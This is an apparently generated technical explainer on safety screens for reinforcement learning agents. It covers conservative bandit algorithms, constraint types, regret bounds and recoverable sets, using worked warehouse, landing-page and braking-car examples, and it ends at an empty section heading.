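# Conservative action screening and safety constraints in sequential reinforcement learning

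## What does it mean to screen an agent's actions?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses actions, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The agent isn't given the right answers, so it has to learn from the results of its own actions, including bad ones. Bad actions are harmless in a simulator but may do serious harm on a road or in a power grid, so engineers often put a check between the agent's choice and its execution. This check, called an action screen, either admits the proposed action or replaces it with another. The control literature also calls such devices safety filters, shields and run time assurance, among other names.

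### A warehouse as a decision process

QuantEcon's online lecture *Inventory Management via Q-Learning* describes a firm that sells one product and decides every day how much to order. The state is the number of units in stock, up to the warehouse's capacity of 20, and the action is the size of the order. Customers arrive after the firm has ordered, and they go elsewhere if the stock runs out. The order arrives overnight, so the next morning's stock is whatever the customers left plus the order. This change of state is called a transition, and it is random because demand is random. The reward is the day's profit. Each unit sells for 1, each unit ordered costs 0.2, and placing an order of any size costs a further 0.8.

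Suppose the firm starts one morning with 3 units in stock and orders 5 more. If customers want 2 units, the firm earns 2 in revenue, pays 1.8 for the order, makes a profit of 0.2 and opens the next day with 6 units. Without the order, it would have made a profit of 2 and opened the next day with 1 unit.

A model like this, in which the next state depends only on the present state, the action and chance, is a Markov decision process (MDP). A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, such as "when stock falls below 3, order enough to bring it to 10".

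On any single day the most profitable order is no order at all, since goods ordered today bring in nothing until tomorrow. A firm that went by the day's profit alone would never order and would soon have nothing to sell. It needs a measure of what a state or an action is worth over time. The value V of a state s under a policy is the expected sum of the rewards from then on:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

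The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At the lecture's 0.98, a profit 35 days away counts for about half. The action value Q is the expected sum if the agent takes action a now and follows the policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

where s′ is the next state. In the warehouse an order always lowers the first term, and it is worth placing when it raises the second by more. The second term is much the larger of the two: under the best policy QuantEcon finds values between about 13 and 18, against daily profits that rarely exceed 1.

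A bandit is the special case with a single state. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives the example of a shop that sells a song or an app. The shop quotes a price to each new customer, who either buys or doesn't and then leaves for good. Because there is no stock to run out, the price quoted to one customer doesn't change the shop's position when the next arrives. The term γE[V(s′)] is therefore the same for every price, and prices differ only in their immediate expected reward.

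### Why a learner has to take chances

All of this assumes that the firm knows how demand behaves. A learner does not, and in the basic bandit problem it sees only the reward of the action it took. A shop that always charges the same price never finds out whether another would have earned more. The learner therefore sometimes has to give up reward to try an action whose effect it does not know. Researchers call this the trade-off between exploration and exploitation.

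Exploration can take a long time. In the second half of QuantEcon's lecture, a learner runs the warehouse with no knowledge of demand, costs or transitions. It uses Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimate of Q for every pair of stock and order and corrects one entry after each day. It places random orders at a rate that starts at 100 per cent and shrinks slowly. After 10,000 days, or 27 years, its policy is still poor. After a million days the policy has improved but differs noticeably from the best one, and more than a third of the orders are still random. Its behaviour closely resembles the optimum only after five million days. Q-learning needs a lot of data. Learners that first build a model of the system typically need fewer samples, but they also start with no knowledge of it.

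The usual score for a learner is its regret, the reward it loses over the run compared with always acting optimally. In a bandit where the best action earns m on average and action a earns μ(a), regret after t rounds is

R(t) = t·m − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(aₜ)].

*Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) defines regret in an MDP as the expected loss from following the learner's policies instead of the optimal one. Agrawal and Jia (2019), in *Learning in structured MDPs with convex cost functions*, compare an inventory learner with a more modest benchmark, the best base-stock policy, which orders stock back up to a fixed level.

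Regret adds up an algorithm's losses regardless of when they occur. The simplest bandit algorithm tries every action equally often, then commits to the one with the best average. Its regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^(2/3), so its average loss per round shrinks towards zero, but *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* describes its performance during the trial phase as "terrible". A firm using the algorithm could go bankrupt during that phase despite the reasonable regret bound.

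To do better, a learner has to track how uncertain its reward estimates are. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the learner has tried an action n times in a run of T rounds. With probability at least 1 − 2/T⁴, the average reward lies within √(2 log T / n) of the true mean. In a run of 1,000 rounds, if an action averages 0.6 after 100 tries, this gives an interval of 0.23 to 0.97 for its true mean. If the average is still 0.6 after 400 tries, the interval narrows to 0.41 to 0.79.

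Many learners choose the action whose confidence interval has the highest upper bound, because such an action is either good or little explored, and is worth trying in both cases. A screen instead uses the pessimistic estimate, which is the lower bound for a reward and the upper bound for a cost. A screen that required a mean reward of at least 0.4 could reject an action after 100 tries and admit it after 400, when the interval is narrower. But a rejected action gets no further tries, so conservative bandit algorithms keep a conservative budget, a surplus of past reward that allows them to take some risks.

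In an MDP, the learner is uncertain about which state an action leads to and what reward it gives. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh et al., 2020) therefore puts confidence intervals around the transition probabilities and the rewards, so that the set of MDPs within those intervals contains the true one with high probability.

### Propose, check, replace

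*The Safety Filter* (2023), a review of the control literature, points out that screens from different traditions share one design. In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) divide this design into a monitor, a fallback (or backup) policy and a rule for intervening. The monitor computes a safety margin for the proposed action in the current state. If the margin exceeds a threshold, the system executes the proposed action; otherwise, it executes the fallback policy's action.

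Suppose the firm running the warehouse wants at most a 1 per cent chance of opening tomorrow with empty shelves. It has 3 units in stock, and the learner proposes to order nothing. Under QuantEcon's demand distribution, the chance that customers want 3 or more units is 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent. This exceeds the limit, so the proposal is rejected and a backup policy places an order instead. A firm that did not know the distribution would have to use an upper bound on that chance, and would reject more proposals. Checking one day ahead is enough only because goods arrive overnight. If delivery took a week, a stock of 3 might already be a dead-end state, in which the shelves are not yet empty but no order can arrive soon enough to keep the risk within the limit.

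*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) defines the check as a function that equals 1 when it has verified an action as safe and 0 otherwise. Because the check is pessimistic, it may reject safe actions but never passes an unsafe one. This is the ideal for a system whose possible behaviour the designer can bound in advance. When the check relies on estimates from data, the same property holds only with high probability.

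The backup policy, which takes over when the learner's proposed action fails the test, can differ from the baseline used to measure the learner's performance. In the conservative algorithms that Garcelon and colleagues study, the known baseline serves both purposes. In other systems, the backup may be an emergency controller that brings a vehicle to a halt, which is safe but useless for ordinary driving.

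Designs also differ in how far they depart from the agent's proposed action. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts switching to a backup controller with modifying the control signal gradually. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish replacement from projection, which picks the verified action closest to the proposed one, and from masking, which lets the learner choose only from verified actions. In their tests on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, every variant kept the system safe, and replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms.

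Replacing the proposed action with a backup makes it harder for the agent to learn, though. Cao and colleagues explain that once the backup takes over, the executed action no longer depends on the proposal, so many different bad proposals produce the same outcome and the agent gets little information about how to improve them. Their system, AutoSafe, executes a weighted average of the proposed and safe actions, with more weight on the safe one as risk rises. In simulated control tasks, AutoSafe kept the controlled system about as safe as standard filters did and matched or beat other safe learning methods at the task itself. The formula for the weights relies on a local linear approximation of the safety margin, so the method gives up some rigour to make the blending smooth. It also requires actions that can be averaged, which rules out choices such as which of two suppliers to use.

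A screen depends on its inputs, however it intervenes. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in physical systems, lists several requirements: fresh state estimates with justified error bounds, feasible corrective actions, and a fallback for when the filter's own calculation fails. A stock count that is off by 3 would defeat the warehouse check above, even if its threshold had been derived carefully.

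### Four kinds of constraint

What the monitor has to estimate depends on the limit it enforces.

Some limits forbid a state outright, such as a rule that a hospital pharmacy must never run out of a certain drug. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe two ways to relax such a limit, by capping either the probability of ever entering the forbidden state during a run or the expected number of steps spent there. For the same numerical cap, the second is stricter. If the expected number of days without the drug is at most 0.05 per year, the chance of any such day that year is at most 5 per cent. The converse is false, because a 5 per cent chance of a 100-day shortage gives 5 expected days without the drug.

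Other limits apply to the cost of each step. For example, the firm's bank may refuse to pay more than 3 for any one day's order. Such a limit can hold on average at each step or with certainty, and it may change over time, as a speed limit changes along a road. If the cost depends only on the present state and action, as the price of an order does, the monitor can check it immediately. But this check does not guarantee that tomorrow's state will allow an affordable action that meets the firm's needs.

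A third kind of limit applies to the total, as when the firm accepts some spoiled goods but no more than 10 units a year. The standard model is the constrained MDP, which adds to the reward a separate cost signal whose expected total must not exceed a limit. The cost has its own value function, defined in the same way as V. Because the limit applies only to the expected total, the firm could spoil 20 units in half of all years and none in the rest and still satisfy a limit of 10. Wachi and colleagues therefore list a stricter version in which the total must not exceed the limit in any run, with probability 1.

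The conservative constraint sets no fixed limit at all. It compares the learner with a baseline policy, a known and acceptable way of acting, and requires the learner to earn at least a fraction 1 − α of what the baseline earns. Garcelon and colleagues give the bandit form. If r(a) is the expected reward of action a and b is the baseline action, then at every time t

r(a₁) + r(a₂) + … + r(aₜ) ≥ (1 − α)·t·r(b).

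Suppose the firm's old ordering rule earns 1 a day and α is 0.1. If each day is a separate bandit round, the learner's expected total earnings must be at least 9 by day 10 and 90 by day 100. It can have bad days if it has already earned enough to cover them.

### Safety during learning and safety afterwards

A limit may apply while the agent learns, after it has finished learning, or throughout. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) includes all three cases in its definition of the field, which covers respecting constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), plain model-free reinforcement learning, which learns a policy without a model of the system, has no intrinsic guarantee that it will respect constraints during learning or deployment.

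A popular family of methods builds the safety limit into the learner's objective, as a penalty or a constraint on the optimisation. The agent then learns safety partly from its own unsafe actions. Krasowski and colleagues note that such methods can violate the limit during training, especially early on, and usually arrive at a safer policy without a formal guarantee for it. Because these methods need no model of the system, accepting that risk is reasonable in a simulator, but it is a poor choice with a real patient. A hard guarantee from the first action onwards requires a model that covers everything safety-relevant the real system might do. Methods with probabilistic guarantees fall between these two approaches and may occasionally allow an unsafe action.

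Safe training does not guarantee a safe policy. An agent trained with a screen may keep proposing unsafe actions because the screen blocked them and the agent never experienced their consequences. If the screen is later removed, the agent can carry out those actions. Krasowski and colleagues found that a small reward penalty for each intervention improved training, and such a penalty at least gives the agent a reason to stop proposing unsafe actions. It is safer to deploy the learned policy and its screen together as one system.

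Nearly all the difficulty of meeting the conservative constraint comes during the learning period. A learner with low regret will eventually earn close to the optimum, which is at least as much as the baseline earns. It is most likely to earn less than the constraint requires in the early rounds, when it knows least and has earned nothing to offset a mistake.

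## Why is a one-step check enough in a bandit?

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to try new versions of its landing page. Each visitor is one round of a bandit, and the reward comes from clicks. The company knows what the current page earns and suspects that another would earn more, but it needs cash and can't afford to fall more than 10 per cent behind its usual revenue at any point. Standard bandit algorithms don't suit it because they experiment "wildly" at first.

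The present page is the baseline, with a known mean reward μ₀ per visitor. There are K alternatives, whose means lie somewhere between 0 and 1. The conservative constraint then requires a total mean reward of at least (1 − α)μ₀t by every round t, and the conservative budget is the surplus over that:

Z(t) = μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(aₜ) − (1 − α)μ₀t

The constraint holds as long as Z never drops below zero. If μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the requirement grows by 0.45 every round and the baseline earns 0.5, so each baseline round adds 0.05 to the budget. An untried page might earn nothing and reduce the budget by 0.45. The learner needs nine baseline rounds to build up that much, so it can try something new in round 10 at the earliest.

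### The algorithm, line by line

Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, is named after the upper confidence bound it uses to choose what to try. Each round has four steps.

1. For each alternative, the algorithm takes the average reward so far and puts a confidence interval around it. If the lower end is negative, it uses 0, since no mean lies below 0. For the baseline, both ends of the interval equal μ₀.
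2. It proposes the action with the highest upper bound.
3. It adds up the lower bounds of all the actions played so far, adds the lower bound of the proposed action and subtracts (1 − α)μ₀t. The result, ξ, is a pessimistic estimate of the budget after the proposed action.
4. If ξ is at least 0, it plays the proposed action. Otherwise it plays the baseline.

In round 9 of the example, ξ = 8 × 0.5 + 0 − 9 × 0.45 = −0.05, so the learner must keep the old page. In round 10, ξ = 9 × 0.5 + 0 − 10 × 0.45 = 0, so it may try a new one.

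The third step applies the latest lower bounds to old trials as well as to the new one. As evidence for a page accumulates, its earlier trials count for more, and the estimated budget recovers without any further baseline rounds. This can take a long time because the model allows noise with a standard deviation of 1, twice the baseline's mean. Suppose there are four alternatives and the intervals may fail with probability 1 in 10,000. Under the simpler of the paper's two interval formulas, a page that averages 0.6 needs 142 trials before its lower bound rises above 0, and about 3,100 before it reaches 0.45 and the page stops drawing on the budget. The page's true mean may well be above the baseline's throughout.

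### Why the check need not look further ahead

The check covers only the coming round. It needs no recovery plan because the learner can always return to the baseline. Whatever the learner has played before, the old page is still available, earns μ₀ on average and adds αμ₀ to the budget each time it is shown. A bad trial also lowers the reward only in its own round. If the tenth visitor sees a hopeless page, the company loses up to 0.45 on that visitor, but the eleventh visitor's response is unaffected.

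The constraint holds whenever the confidence intervals contain the true means, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ for a δ that the designer picks. The learner plays an alternative only when ξ is at least 0, so the true budget after that round is also at least 0. Each baseline round after that adds to the budget. Disappointing results may later push the estimate ξ below 0, but this only stops further trials. It doesn't change the true budget, which depends on what the learner has played.

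Control engineers call a screen recursively feasible if finding an admissible action now guarantees that it will find one at every later step. This holds automatically in a bandit, but not in the warehouse from the previous section, because a trial that leaves the shelves empty also lowers what the old ordering rule will earn the next day.

### What the caution costs

Baseline rounds keep the company solvent, but each of them loses reward if a better page exists. Their number has a limit, though. UCB tries a page whose mean is Δ below the best at most about 4L/Δ² times, where L is a factor that grows logarithmically with the length of the run. After that, the page's upper bound is too low for UCB to propose it again. The total that such trials can take out of the budget is therefore limited, and each baseline round pays back αμ₀. From this Wu and colleagues derive that, with probability at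 least 1 − δ, the regret over n rounds is at most of the order of

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀).

The first term is UCB's regret without the constraint. The second is the regret the constraint adds, which grows only logarithmically with n. In the example, 1/(αμ₀) is 20, and halving α would double it. The constraint adds less regret when the baseline is close to the best action, because each round spent on the baseline then loses little.

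A more obvious approach, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, is to show only the old page until the company's surplus covers the worst regret that UCB might run up over the whole period, and then let UCB run freely. That worst case rarely happens, whereas Conservative UCB needs only enough surplus to cover the next trial. BudgetFirst's first phase lasts about √(Kn)/(αμ₀) rounds, so the factor of 20 now multiplies the main term of the regret bound. With four alternatives and 10,000 visitors, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is 4,000 for BudgetFirst and 200 + 80 for Conservative UCB.

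No algorithm that satisfies the constraint can avoid the additive term. For any such algorithm, in a long enough run, some set of means makes its expected regret at least about the larger of K/(51αμ₀) and √(Kn)/7. Conservative UCB's worst-case regret is therefore optimal up to constants and the logarithmic factor. The lower bound holds even if the company checks its revenue only once, at the end of the run.

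A simulation in the same paper illustrates how much easier the problem is when the constraint is checked only at the end. The baseline had a mean of 0.5, one alternative had 0.6 and the other three had 0.4, and each result was averaged over about 4,000 runs. With α = 0.1, the average regret of Conservative UCB came close to that of plain UCB as the runs grew longer. Over a fixed 10,000 rounds, its regret rose further above plain UCB's as α approached zero. Unbalanced MOSS, an older algorithm that has to meet the constraint only in the last round, had very low regret but broke the constraint early on. Conservative UCB did only slightly worse when it had to estimate μ₀, and its regret bound in that case is of the same order.

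All this assumes that each page's mean stays fixed. Wu and colleagues also consider rewards chosen by an adversary, with a baseline whose reward is a constant μ₀. The same approach of building up surplus reward before exploring still satisfies the constraint, but the proven bound on the regret added by the constraint rises to the order of KL²/(αμ₀)², so the factor of 20 becomes 400. They could not tell whether the adversarial problem is that much harder or whether a better algorithm or analysis would lower the bound.

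### Estimating the budget less pessimistically

A worst-case bound is a poor guide to ordinary cases. To find the source of the extra regret, *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) compared Conservative UCB with a version that was given the true budget. That version had almost the same regret as plain UCB. So the constraint itself added almost no regret, and nearly all the extra regret came from the pessimistic estimate of the budget, which kept the learner on the baseline long after the true budget was large enough to explore.

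Garcelon and colleagues' own algorithm, CLUCB2, starts from the rewards the learner has received and subtracts an allowance for luck. Good and bad luck partly cancel in a total, so this allowance can be smaller than the sum of separate allowances for each action, by a factor of roughly √d for d actions. If the favourite fails the check, CLUCB2 chooses the action with the highest upper bound among those that pass, and plays it if that bound beats the baseline, instead of falling back on the baseline immediately. Garcelon and colleagues could not prove a better rate than the older algorithms have, but CLUCB2 did better in their experiments. Its regret fell further when they enforced the constraint only at checkpoints, as a manager who reviews the figures every few days might do.

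*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2021) goes further and drops estimates from the check. Wu and colleagues' constraint concerns mean rewards, so a company can satisfy it and still, through bad luck, have less money than it needs. Du and colleagues instead use a sample-path constraint, which applies to the rewards actually received and must hold in every run. Their algorithm, GenCB, adds up the rewards received so far, counts the proposed action's reward as zero, and allows the action if the total would still meet the requirement.

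In the example, the learner again needs nine baseline rounds to build enough budget for the first trial. But if that trial gives a reward of 1, the budget rises by 0.55 and the learner can try again at once, whereas Conservative UCB might have to keep building up budget through 142 tries. The regret added by the constraint no longer grows with the length of the run. The stricter guarantee adds less regret because the check counts rewards already received, which need no confidence interval. However, the baseline must give a constant reward, or at least one within known positive limits. A bank deposit, one of Du and colleagues' examples, meets this condition, but a landing page doesn't, since any visitor may leave without clicking.

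### Actions that resemble each other

In the setup so far, trying one page gives the learner no information about the others. In a linear bandit, each action has d known features, and its mean reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights, so one trial gives information about every action with similar features. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) extends the conservative constraint to this setting with an algorithm called CLUCB.

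CLUCB keeps a set of all the weights that are consistent with the data and proposes the action that looks best under the most favourable weights in the set. To check that action, it finds the lowest total reward that any weights in the set give for all past trials plus the proposed one, adds the known rewards of the baseline rounds and compares the result with the requirement. The same weights must apply to every trial, so the estimate is less pessimistic than one that assumes the worst about each trial separately. Over T rounds, the regret is at most of the order of d√T log T, as for the unconstrained algorithm, plus a term that does not depend on T.

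The features may change from round to round, for example with the visitor's age or location. Unlike the state of an MDP, this context does not depend on the learner's earlier choices. The one-step check therefore still works, provided the baseline earns a reward of at least r in every context. Each baseline round then adds at least αr to the budget.

### When nothing can be saved up

A budget lets the learner treat the tenth visitor badly because the first nine were treated well. That may be acceptable when revenue is at stake, but hardly with patients in a clinical trial. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) therefore requires the expected reward of every action to be at least 1 − α times the baseline's. In the example, the expected reward in each round must be at least 0.45, however well the earlier rounds went.

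The check becomes simpler, requiring only that the proposed action's lower bound be at least 0.45. An untried action has a lower bound of 0, so it fails, and no budget can permit a first try. If the options are unrelated, as landing pages may be, the learner can never choose anything but the baseline.

In a linear bandit with continuous actions, Moradipari and colleagues mix the baseline action with a small random one, in proportions 1 − ρ and ρ. They choose ρ small enough that the reward does not fall below the limit even in the worst random direction. If the baseline earns 0.5, α is 0.1 and the weights have a length of at most 1, ρ can be 0.05/1.5, or one thirtieth. A doctor could vary a dose by that much, but could not use this method to choose between two operations, because they can't be mixed. These small variations soon reveal enough about the weights for bolder actions to pass the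 check. The learner needs only about log T of these conservative rounds, whereas the best earlier bound was of order √T.

The company can also meet the limit by choosing pages at random. If it shows each visitor the new page with probability 0.1 and the old page otherwise, the expected reward is at least 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, exactly the limit, even if the new page earns nothing. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) studies limits on the cost of each round that must hold either with high probability or in expectation. For limits in expectation, it gives an efficient algorithm when the options are unrelated. In a medical trial, a limit in expectation may be little help to a patient who is assigned the bad treatment.

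*Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall, 2025) proves that a network of N agents can cut regret by a factor of about √N by sharing exploration, even if each agent communicates only with its neighbours, and that the stage-wise constraint adds only lower-order terms. While the agents exchange results, they all repeat the last action. This is safe in a bandit with a fixed baseline, because an action that has met the constraint once will meet it every time.

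In *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits*, Lin and Moothedath (2026) consider T tasks with d features each, whose weights share a hidden structure of only r dimensions. Their regret bound over N rounds per task is of order √(rNT), compared with Td√N when the tasks are learned separately. In their default simulation, with 100 tasks, 100 features and r = 2, their bound is about 700 times smaller, ignoring constants and logarithms. In tests on synthetic data and MovieLens film ratings, their algorithm never broke the constraint. Moradipari and colleagues' method, applied to each task separately, never broke it either but had higher regret. Two methods without safeguards broke it many times.

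Lin and Moothedath's algorithm, however, stays safe in a different way from the others. It mixes random actions into the baseline during an opening phase, then plays whatever action looks best without checking each one. It relies on its estimates being accurate enough by the end of the opening phase. The simulated rewards also had almost no noise (a standard deviation of 0.001), so the tests give little evidence of how the algorithm would perform with noisy data.

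### When the learner cannot see the budget

The budget requires an estimate of how much each action earns, but many systems only learn which of two options a user prefers, such as two chatbot answers. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026) show in *Conservative Dueling Bandits* that the check from CLUCB can then fail. Comparisons reveal differences in quality but may never reveal its general level. In that case the pessimistic estimate never improves, so the learner keeps falling back on the baseline and regret grows in proportion to time. Falling back also teaches the learner nothing, because comparing the baseline with itself amounts to a coin toss.

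Deb and colleagues solve the first problem by scoring each option by its probability of beating the best one available, which depends only on differences between options. For the second, they count only the better of the two options shown. Any pair that includes the baseline is then safe, so the learner can choose the other option to gain information. With these changes, the budget works as before, and the extra loss from the constraint again does not grow with the length of the run.

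Deb and colleagues tested this with 50 options per round, α = 0.05 and 10,000 rounds. The unconstrained learner's total score fell to 0.839 of the baseline's and stayed below the required 0.95 for roughly the first 100 rounds. The conservative learner never fell below 0.991, but had 1.39 times the regret of the unconstrained learner. Always choosing the baseline had 3.5 times the regret of the conservative learner. In a harder test with non-linear preferences and α = 0.02, the conservative learner also satisfied the constraint, but had 2.69 times the regret of the unconstrained one. The algorithms had been tuned beforehand, and in the first test the conservative learner's confidence intervals were only a twentieth as wide as the theorem requires, so the theorem does not guarantee that the learner would satisfy the constraint there.

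A learner that always satisfies the conservative constraint may still fall far behind the baseline. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) points out that the permitted loss grows in proportion to time. With μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, it reaches 50,000 after a million rounds. A stricter rule would limit the total shortfall to a fixed amount. But if the learner sees only the results of its own actions and the baseline always plays the same action, regret under this rule grows in proportion to time in the worst case, because the learner can't try other actions enough to learn about them without risking breaking the limit.

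Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm*, get close to the stricter rule by assuming a more varied baseline. They study semi-bandits, in which an action is a set of parts, such as the roads that make up a route, and the learner sees the loss on every part it uses. If the baseline picks its routes at random and uses every road at least occasionally, following it also provides information about routes it never takes. Their algorithm, DUET, gives the learner's choices more weight as evidence accumulates that they beat the baseline's. Its expected shortfall against the baseline grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. If the baseline uses each road at least a tenth of the time, the bound on this shortfall after a million rounds is 56 times the largest possible loss in a single round. DUET's regret against the best fixed route grows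 roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, even if an adversary sets the losses.

Without the assumption about the baseline, keeping the shortfall logarithmic can force regret of order T/log T, which is hardly better than not learning. DUET's guarantee is also weaker than Wu and colleagues' in one respect, because it limits the average shortfall over many runs at any given time, whereas theirs holds throughout a single run with high probability.

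These methods are all for bandits. Deb and colleagues leave open how to extend their method to reinforcement learning, where the check would have to account for the states the learner's own policy leads to.

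## How can an action that is safe now make a later violation unavoidable?

In an MDP, unlike in a bandit, an action can change what is possible later. Garcelon and colleagues point out that an action can be safe for a single step and still lead to a region where the learner can no longer satisfy the constraint. They were discussing the conservative constraint, but the problem is easier to see with a rule that forbids some states outright.

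### A car and a wall

A car is 10 cells from a wall and moving at speed 4. At each step it lowers its speed by 1, keeps it or raises it by 1, and then moves as many cells as its new speed. It can't reverse. It may reach the wall, at distance 0, but a move that would take it any further is a crash.

Suppose a learner proposes to accelerate. The car would move 5 cells and have 5 left, so a one-step check allows the action. A two-step check allows it too, because the car could then brake to speed 4 and still have one cell left. On the third step, even full braking only slows the car to speed 3, so it runs past the one remaining cell.

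| Step | Accelerate, then brake | Hold speed, then brake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | speed 4, 10 cells left | speed 4, 10 cells left |
| 1 | speed 5, 5 left | speed 4, 6 left |
| 2 | speed 4, 1 left | speed 3, 3 left |
| 3 | speed 3, crash | speed 2, 1 left |
| 4 | | speed 1, 0 left |
| 5 | | speed 0, 0 left |

If the car holds its speed for one step and then brakes, it stops exactly at the wall.

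The car crashes on the third step because of a mistake on the first. A car at speed 5 with 5 cells left has broken no rule, but it is in a dead-end state because every continuation ends in a crash. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) call such states irrecoverable in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*. They give the example of a car that hasn't touched a pedestrian but would hit them even if it braked immediately.

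Whether a state is a dead end depends on everything that affects what happens next. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) give the example of a car one metre from a wall, which is safe if parked but lethal at high speed. A screen that receives only the car's current distance from the wall can't distinguish these cases. If a screen receives only positions, it has to store some of them. Cano and colleagues prove that the last two positions are enough to enforce a limit on acceleration, and that limiting each higher order of change, such as the rate at which acceleration changes, requires one more position.

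Dead ends also occur in medicine, where a patient's death can become unavoidable some time before it happens. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) uses a value function to identify them. A bad outcome has a reward of −1, everything else has a reward of 0, and rewards are not discounted. The value of a state under the best treatment is then minus the lowest achievable probability of a bad outcome, so a dead end has a value of exactly −1. With discounting, a dead end would have a higher value the further away death was.

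### Which states can still be saved

Under full braking from speed v, the car moves v − 1 cells, then v − 2, and so on down to 1, which adds up to v(v − 1)/2. No other sequence of actions covers less ground, because after k steps the speed can't be below v − k. The car can therefore avoid the wall for ever exactly when

distance ≥ v(v − 1)/2.

The states that satisfy this inequality form the recoverable set. The car needs 6 cells at speed 4 and 10 at speed 5. In the example, accelerating to speed 5 leaves it with only 5 cells, while staying at speed 4 leaves it with the 6 it needs.

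*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) derives the same kind of curve for a more realistic car that can brake at 10 metres per second squared. At speed v, the car needs v²/20 metres to stop, which is 5 metres at 10 metres per second and 20 metres at 20 metres per second.

Few systems have such a neat formula, but a general procedure can find the set by working backwards. Bertsekas (1972), in *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*, studied it for systems with unpredictable disturbances. For any set of states Z, define

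R(Z) = the states in Z with at least one action that surely leads to a state in Z,

where "surely" means whatever chance does. Start with Z₀, the set of all permitted states, and compute Z₁ = R(Z₀), Z₂ = R(Z₁) and so on until a round deletes nothing. For a car with a top speed of 5, the distance needed to survive each round is:

| | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 | Speed 4 | Speed 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
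| Z₀ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z₁ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Z₂ | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Z₃ | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Z₄ | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |

The first round deletes the states from which every action leads directly to a crash. The second deletes those from which every action leads to a crash or to a state deleted in the first round. The state with speed 5 and 5 cells left survives the first round, but the second deletes it. A fifth round deletes nothing more, and the last row matches the formula.

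If the number of states is finite, the procedure must end, because every round except the last deletes at least one state. It can still take a lot of computation. Cano and colleagues ran versions of it for a vehicle on a grid of about 540 by 120 positions, with limits on speed, acceleration and two higher derivatives. Their fastest version took 24 seconds on a laptop. With a higher top speed and looser limits, no version finished within a minute.

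The procedure is strict because a limit that must "surely" hold has to hold even in unlikely cases. Suppose the car may slide one extra cell whenever it moves. At speed 4 it then needs 9 cells to stop instead of 6, even if slides are rare, and in the opening example it has to brake immediately. Some limits become impossible to meet. If the warehouse must never sell out during the day, the first round deletes every state, because its demand distribution has no upper limit. The firm then has to accept a small probability of selling out or assume a maximum demand.

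### Why the screen always finds an action

A simple screen admits an action only if every state it might lead to is in the recoverable set. If the system is in the set now, at least one action passes the screen, because the procedure kept deleting states until every remaining state had an action certain to keep the system in the set. Any action that passes leads to another state in the set, where the same argument applies, so the screen is recursively feasible. Since the set contains only permitted states, a system that starts in it never violates the limit.

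The screen also admits every action that a safe policy could take. A state is good if some policy starting there is certain to avoid violations forever. Such a policy's next action can lead only to good states, because continuing the policy from any of them also avoids violations. Every good state is permitted and has an action that is certain to lead to a good state, so the procedure never deletes one. The recoverable set therefore contains every good state, and the screen admits any action that is certain to lead to a state in that set.

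If the car's proposed new speed is u, it moves u cells and then needs u(u − 1)/2 more to stop, so the screen allows u when the distance is at least u(u + 1)/2. With 10 cells left, it allows speed 4 and rejects speed 5. The screen checks only the next state because computing the set already accounted for later ones.

In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove that a learner that starts inside the recoverable set stays there throughout training if every action passes through such a screen, whatever algorithm it uses. An algorithm that converges in ordinary MDPs also converges behind the screen, and the best policy available there earns as much reward as the best safe policy. In their simulations, the screened learners had no violations during training, and their final performance matched or exceeded that of unscreened ones. The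 performance result concerns the end of learning, so it is compatible with Cao and colleagues' finding that agents learn little from replaced actions during training. The theorem also assumes that the designer has the exact recoverable set.

The recoverable set assumes the best possible response to danger, so a screen may have to use a smaller set. If the car's backup policy reacts one step late, the car needs v(v + 1)/2 cells to stop, or 10 instead of 6 at speed 4. In Yang and colleagues' braking simulation, a learned policy early in training crashed from high speeds at which full braking would have prevented a crash. The region it could keep safe grew during training and came close to that of an optimal controller after 10,000 iterations. Shields, barrier functions and predictive filters all rely on the recoverable set or a smaller set with the same property.

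### How far ahead is far enough?

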